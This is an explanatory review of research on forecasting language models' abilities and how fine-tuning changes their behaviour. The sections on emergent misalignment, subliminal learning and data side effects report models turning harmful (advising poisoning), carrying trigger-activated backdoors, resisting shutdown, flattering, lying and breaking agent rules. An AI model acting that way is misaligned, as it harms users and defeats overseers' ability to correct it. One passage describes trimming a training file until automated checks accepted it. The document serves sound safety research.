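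In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

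The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the type of model or its training task was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, then beat chance. Even GPT-3's developers, who had full access to the model, had misjudged what more scale would do.

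Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that the scoring rule creates these jumps. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20:

| Accuracy per token | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
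|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 1% | 4% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden success. (Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but GPT-3's scores roughly followed this pattern.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how answers are scored. When GPT-3's arithmetic was scored by how many digits needed correcting, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as model size increased. A short test can miss rare successes, and with more questions even the smallest version did better than chance. The paper also examined the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these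 appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

This reply helps explain sudden abilities, but forecasting them is still difficult. If someone predicts 95% accuracy per token and the actual figure is 93%, 23% of 20-token answers will be fully correct instead of the predicted 36%. The jump also matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, such as a bank that can't use an account number with one wrong digit.

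The scoring rule does not explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, both of which change gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps, but that others also appear in gradual measures and inside the model during training.

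Chance also makes prediction harder. Training starts from random parameter values, so two models with the same design and training data can perform differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could solve the 40-digit problems and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could, by chance, see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump in performance.

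The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, randomly reset part of each, and retrained them on news articles and exam questions. Some copies failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create it. With 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all copies scored around or above the guessing level. These models are small or only partly retrained, and the exam result mostly reflects whether they learned the answer format. But if large models behave similarly, the best forecast for some abilities will be the probability that a training run produces them.

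### How multiple-choice scoring hides the trend

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, even though the p^20 argument doesn't apply because the model only has to prefer one of the listed answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the trend disappears, using five families of models and twelve tests. For each question, they measured the correlation between the result and the amount of training computation across the models in a family, where 1 means that more computation always gave a better result.

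Calculating a score starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at this stage. Converting the logarithm to an ordinary probability doesn't change the order of the models.

The scorer then considers only the listed answers, dividing the correct answer's probability by their total probability. After this step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the scorer awards a point if the correct answer is the most probable one on the list, which weakens the correlation further.

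Suppose a small model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, of which A is correct. It gives A a probability of 2%, B 1%, and C and D 0.5% each. The remaining 96% goes to other text. A has half of the four options' total probability, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives A 20%, B 30%, and C and D 5% each. The correct answer is ten times as likely as before, but its share of the four options' total has dropped to a third, and the model gets the question wrong.

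To forecast the score, we therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. Averaging over many questions does not solve this, because the effect of a shift between two wrong answers depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the right one. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper presented as a way to make jumps disappear, doesn't solve it either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

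Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together. However, for any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Finding a strong correlation among existing models is also easier than forecasting the next model's performance, so even the 90% figure does not show that researchers can predict the first stage for a much larger model.

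### How often forecasts of test scores hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

The pattern can also change with the details of an experiment. Two research groups had ten tasks in common, and three of those tasks scaled differently in the two groups' results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one group's models and improved smoothly in the other's. The groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

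The choice of text on which researchers measure loss can reverse their conclusion about which training data is better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. At a given loss, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on program code.

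Forecasts work better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss then matches ability closely, even across different model designs. When the data differ, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on tasks. A developer enlarging its own model without changing the data is therefore much better placed to forecast performance than an outsider comparing several companies' models.

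An outsider could instead estimate how well the best models of a given size perform. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones, for models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of initial training computation exceed. Most of the models had received further training, so the curves estimate what developers can achieve, after further training, from a given amount of initial computation. For 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times the amount used to train Chinchilla, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

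The curves were fitted to the scores of models from one period and then checked against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many new models scored above the curve because developers had found ways to get higher scores from the same amount of computation.

This success is limited. A curve drawn at a perfect score would also be only two points off, since 100% of models would fall on or below it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises curves for being too high, and by that measure their curve had about 21% less error than a flat line that ignores computation. They checked only amounts of computation that the earlier models had covered, so the results show how well the curves predict newer models of familiar sizes, but not larger ones.

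### Forecasting a run that is already under way

Once training has started, a forecaster can also use observations from the run so far. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when small models would learn to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier. Earlier research had shown that a simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Howe trained 30 models with the same settings but different random starting values, and the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps.

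A rise in the simpler mechanism came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the time the ability appeared in all 15 of the other runs. A forecast based only on the overall range would need an interval of 1,750 steps to cover every run. A threshold on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

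Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It was right for all 10 models of a different width, and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. Howe also built a language in which looking back one token is useful in itself, and prevented the models from learning to continue sequences. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 of these runs. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, gave none.

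The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), but a proportional rule still worked. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm came. Predicting an ability this way requires knowing which ability to look for and what comes before it, and Howe does not claim that the method is ready for the largest models.

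Language models can also make such forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them on 682 real training runs. The models received the first 20% of each run, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and had to predict the rest of the curve. A skill score of 0 means a forecaster did no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

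On loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, meaning its typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. A curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment scored 0.62, so that information added little on these smooth curves. The gap was wider for reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs. Its curves show the average reward and are much noisier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on them, and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.13. On runs that members of the public had uploaded, often with few measurements, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 and the curve-fitting program 0.07.

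The researchers also trained 72 small models themselves. In half of them, a code change froze some parameters partway through training, after the part of the curve that the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Since every pair involved the same change, a forecaster only had to recognize that the change would do harm to get them all right. More impressively, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast that the change would increase loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

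Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error in forecasting loss curves by 39%. Letting the models run code and search the literature cost several times as much and improved the forecasts little or not at all.

Failures were the hardest to predict. The researchers compared 100 training runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When the forecast was made just 2% of the planned training before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, only one forecaster caught at least half of the failures, and it monitored the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the runs as failed.

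## Predicting how further training will change behaviour

A developer can accurately forecast the loss of a fine-tuning run and still not know how the model will behave afterwards. Even reading every training example may not help, because many rules fit the same examples.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its chatbot on 5,000 conversations in which staff recommend the bank's own savings account to people who ask about saving. The model could learn to recommend that account to savers, to recommend the bank's products to everyone, or to put the bank's interests ahead of the customer's. These rules give the same answers on the training examples, and therefore the same loss, but different advice to a customer in debt.

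The result of further training depends partly on the model's existing parameters and the training procedure. *Patterning* (2026) describes an idealised form of learning that, among rules with equal loss, favours the one with the lowest *local learning coefficient*, which is roughly the rule that the most nearby parameter settings produce. A person cannot tell which rule this is by reading the training examples.

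Developers also train models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) shows how this can teach something unintended. In theory, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose people mostly preferred accurate answers, but these also tended to be flattering, so the reward is 1 for accuracy plus 0.5 for flattery. If β is 0.5, accuracy raises an answer's probability relative to others by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and flattery raises it by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, so the model becomes more flattering although nobody wanted that.

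### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

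The effect varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the user asked for code. An open coding model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder, also became misaligned. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several variations that the team tried:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
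| 6,000 insecure answers | Strong misalignment |
| 500 insecure answers | Little misalignment |
| Secure answers to the same requests | No misalignment |
| Insecure answers, with users asking for insecure code for educational purposes | No misalignment |
| Insecure answers only when a trigger appears in the request | Normal without the trigger, strong misalignment with it |

The educational version is the most informative because the answers were identical and only the requests differed, so insecure code alone doesn't cause the change. A developer who tested the trigger version without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong.

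Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results were, and the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising". The team had not expected them either. In *Finding emergent misalignment*, Betley explains that the experiment was meant to test whether a model can tell that it writes insecure code. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file, so Betley removed the most suspicious examples until it passed. If only 2,000 examples had been left instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. He then happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and its low rating led the team to ask more questions. One of these asks for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and its final wording produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time.

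### Explanations of emergent misalignment

OpenAI's researchers proposed that a model learns many *personas*, or types of character, from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice strengthens an immoral persona, which then also affects the model's answers on other subjects. The researchers found that further fine-tuning could reverse the change.

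Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a fine-tuned model generalises to new prompts according to their similarity to its training data. Using the model from before fine-tuning, they averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from this average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to produce more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ranking.

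A developer can measure these distances before fine-tuning and use them to estimate which prompts will be affected most, but not how harmful the model will become overall. The correlation also comes from averages of up to 20 prompts, in the layer where it was strongest, so forecasts for single prompts would be worse. Distance did not reliably predict the effect of rewording a prompt. Another measure did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but Li and colleagues had to fit it to the answers of a model they had already fine-tuned.

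They also offer evidence against the persona explanation. When they told the original models to act evil, harmfulness was almost uncorrelated with distance on average (−0.08, against −0.75 for fine-tuned models). But in Olmo, one of the four models, the two correlations were nearly equal. The results also don't rule out a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which the immoral character appears more readily on questions that resemble the training data.

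Li and colleagues have stronger evidence against the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction, a pattern of activations that researchers can remove to stop the misaligned behaviour. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

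Emergent misalignment also depends on details that seem unimportant. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on unusual but harmless preferences, about the same as other researchers had found with deliberately bad code.

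Some of these differences may come from the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Two models with the same rate can also misbehave in different ways.

### Subliminal learning and other odd effects

A developer can't always find the cause of a bad trait in the text of the training data. One example is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat"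 much more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains how numbers can carry such a preference. Telling the teacher to love cats has about the same effect as adding a fixed set of values, a *steering vector*, to its activations. The vector makes the teacher favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector and therefore the same preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different kinds of model represent cats differently, which explains why the trait rarely passes between them.

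Their explanation also yields predictions. For each of 16 animals, they added that animal's vector to a model that had not been fine-tuned and recorded how often the model named the animal. This rate correlated at 0.75 with how often a student named the animal after training. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. But the method requires knowing what the teacher was told, so it does not help with numbers from an unknown source.

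Subliminal learning may be uncommon in practice. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. One student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when its system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, as in training, but in 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not say how that service trains models.

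Readable data can have odd effects too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. It also mentions that a data set for teaching business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after deployment.

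### Scoring a data set before training

One way to look for such effects in advance uses *persona vectors*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. To check whether a data set will make a model more flattering, a developer would:

1. Have the model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions not to.
2. Average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector for flattery.
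3. Run the model on a training example and measure how far its activations lie along that vector.
4. Do the same with the model's own answer to the same prompt, and subtract.

Suppose the training answer measures 5.0 along the vector and the model's own answer measures 2.2. The difference of 2.8 means the example would push the model towards flattery. Averaging these differences over all examples gives a score for the data set. The method can flag examples that ordinary content filters miss, but only for traits that somebody has thought to check. Another reason for caution is that Li and colleagues found that models told to behave badly can differ from models that learned to do so in fine-tuning.

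Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, compared the forecasts of a related method with what happened. They averaged a model's activations over the whole training set, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and used the answers as a forecast. This took much less computing time than fine-tuning. They tried it on data that seemed harmless but had been designed to pass on a preference, and these were the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

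| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but missed most of the change, and the one for New York was completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the outcome, a real forecaster could not have picked that multiple, because the outcome would not yet be known.

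Bhalla and colleagues search a set of preferred and rejected answers for features that are significantly more common in one group, so the developer does not have to name a trait first. A person then decides which of these features the model should not learn. In Dolci, a widely used public data set, they found signs that training would weaken a model's safeguards. Models trained on Dolci did become easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

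### Estimating the effect of single examples

If a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. The most direct test would be to leave one out, train again and compare the results, but this would take a separate training run for every example. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

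Here g(example) lists the effect that a small change to each parameter would have on the loss for that example, and g(output) lists the same for the output in question. If the lists are similar, learning the example also makes the output more likely. H describes how quickly these effects change as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ gives more weight to parameters that can change a lot with little effect on the overall loss.

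Suppose a model has two parameters, and the lists are (2, 1) for the example and (3, −1) for the output. Without H, the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the example seems to have made the output more likely. If H⁻¹ scales the first parameter by 0.1 and the second by 1, the influence is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the example seems to have made the output slightly less likely. How researchers handle H can therefore reverse the conclusion. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it usually hasn't.

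*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on a range of tasks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. In another study it cites, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding text that stated a fact.

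Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, which confirmed that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions gave these sentences high scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the fact or construction. Scoring such sentences highly may not always be an error, since a model can learn a construction partly from related ones.

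Leaving out one example can also be the wrong test. Emergent misalignment was weak with 500 insecure answers and strong with 6,000, so removing any single answer would probably change almost nothing, even though the answers together caused the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence more broadly, as how much a behaviour changes when an example is given more or less weight. The behaviour can be anything that researchers can measure in a suitable form. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, measuring the effect on a concept, instead of on the loss for one output, finds examples of the target trait more directly.

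### Can people or models foresee the result?

Ye and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether machine learning researchers could predict how a data set would change a model's behaviour. They used an automated search to find 6,575 small data sets that look like ordinary training material but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One set contains everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They then showed researchers 64 of the sets and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They analysed the answers of the 21 participants who passed an attention check.

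In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the data set caused. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many data sets caused several behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%. However, about two thirds of the data sets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have done about as well as the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol also gave it often. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

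The language model was clearly better, but both chose from a list of eight behaviours, which a developer would not have. When Claude Opus 4.8 suggested four possible side effects without a list, none matched the intended one for 19% of the data sets in the whole collection. Perfect forecasts may not be possible, because some data sets did not have the same effect when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

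Models can also learn to make such forecasts. In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, Qiu trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the results of many fine-tuning experiments. The trained model predicted how harmful a model would become on one subject after training on another, and did so better than simple baselines. A half-billion-parameter model did not beat the baselines. Qiu could not test the method on truly surprising cases, because attempts to reproduce them in models of up to 14 billion parameters failed.

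Extra information can make a forecast worse. When Zhao and colleagues asked language models to predict the loss in fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5 did better with only the start of the loss curve than with a full description of the experiment. In one group of runs, being told that training would repeat its data several times led it to predict 2.7 times the actual fall in loss. It usually cited memorisation or overfitting, which is sensible as a general rule, but the effect in these runs was much smaller than it predicted.

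Published examples probably make fine-tuning look less predictable than it is, since few people report a run that went as expected. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how well one could have foreseen a known outcome, makes it look more predictable. Ye and colleagues' participants did little better than guessing, but after seeing the answers they rated their surprise at an average of only 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 5, even for data sets whose intended effect three language models had all missed. Hindsight bias may explain this moderate rating, but the participants also knew from the start that the data would have some odd effect.

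Qiu remarks that someone who has seen a few examples of emergent misalignment can easily predict that it will extend to new kinds of bad advice. It is also easy to explain afterwards, because a model that gives people insecure code without warning is harming them, so it may learn to harm them in other ways. But it would have seemed just as natural for GPT-4o to write bad code and stay helpful on everything else, which is almost exactly what GPT-4o mini did.

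## Predicting answers to new prompts and error rates in use

After training, a developer can test the model, but users will soon send it prompts that nobody has tried. A forecaster may want to know whether the model will answer a particular new question correctly, or how often it will misbehave across millions of conversations.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate each question on 18 demands to improve on forecasts that use only a model's average score. The demands include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives the example of a well-known psychology test. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne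 moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by hand would take too long, so GPT-4o rated them all. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and profiled each model's abilities. To find a model's success rate at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they kept only the questions that demand that level and no more than level 3 of any other ability, so other demands probably didn't cause the failures. They repeated this for every level and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability in logical reasoning is the level at which it gets half of the questions right.

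A profile can explain results that look contradictory. One 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both tests are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K typically demand levels 2 and 1 respectively, while the demands in OlymMATH Hard are around 4 and sometimes 5. The model also did slightly worse on the science test GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning, but the model scored lower because it also demands scientific knowledge.

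To forecast single answers, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program on each model's past results. It takes a question's demand ratings, plus a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and outputs the probability that the model will succeed. They scored it by *AUROC*. If we pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. They compared it with two forecasters that used the text of the question instead of the ratings:

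| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings were no more accurate than those of a fine-tuned language model, but that model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the small program took four seconds (not counting the work of rating the questions). The ratings helped more on unfamiliar material. The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the results by an average of one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

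*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of forecasts that were right. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.83. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the collection has very few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

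This problem has since grown because today's models are much stronger than o1. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still offers the original set of questions. Other researchers have used the approach for new purposes. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated its own selection of test questions and found none at level 5 on any scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the ratings to measure propensities, which concern what a model tends to do and not just what it can do.

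### Whether stronger models are more coherent

A forecaster can also use a model's answers to some prompts to predict its answers to related ones, if the answers are consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting which condition of a social science experiment would give the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do.

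They assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. If a prompt tells the model to act only when the probability is above a threshold τ, a simple version of their formula is:

log-odds of acting = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

Suppose a model assigns a patient a 30% chance of kidney disease and is instructed to order a test if the chance is above 20%. The model orders the test 63% of the time if β is 1 and 94% of the time if β is 5, so a higher β makes it easier to predict.

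For the most capable models, z ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, on a measure similar to AUROC. The figure was much lower for weaker models. The best models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the areas and tested it on the third. For these models, asking for one probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together.

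Rewording the decision also affected strong models less. The same decision can be worded as a 20% threshold for acting, as a bet that wins four points or loses one, or as a rule that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

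Stronger models do seem to be more predictable in this sense, but a coherent model can still be consistently wrong, and we can't use z to tell when. The result is therefore compatible with the difficulty of forecasting o1's successes. Smolin and Wilder also studied only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. When they had two models write out their reasoning before stating a probability, about half of the variation between answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning a run took, so predictions based on one run were usually less accurate for another.

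### Asking the model what it would do

If a strong model's stated probability predicts its decisions so well, perhaps we could simply ask it how it would behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. They tested six small or medium-sized models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

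In one evaluation, a user disputes the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in on each exam subject. The model then has to predict these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so it scored 0.

These are the average correlations over all models and evaluations:

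| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing records of its own behaviour | 0.19 |
| A different model that saw the same records | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 |
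| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact items | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the two questions appear to have worked equally well. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models almost as well as they fitted that model (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, but little knowledge of their own peculiarities.

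For some evaluations, the last row shows only that models are much alike, which leaves little for self-knowledge to add. When the task was to predict which exam subjects a model would find hard, for example, only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to the model. But in an evaluation of whether agents follow company policy, the share was about 97%, and the average of other models was useless (−0.09). The model's own prediction from the exact items was hardly better (0.11), though this was a harsh test, since the model saw only the start of each task and had to imagine a long interaction.

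Models' predictions about themselves were more flattering than their predictions about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, the rate a model predicted for itself from a description was 15 percentage points lower on average. A developer who has to rely on a model's predictions would do better to ask it about AI agents in general.

The largest models did not do noticeably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their unaided self-reports were better by 0.02 (margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

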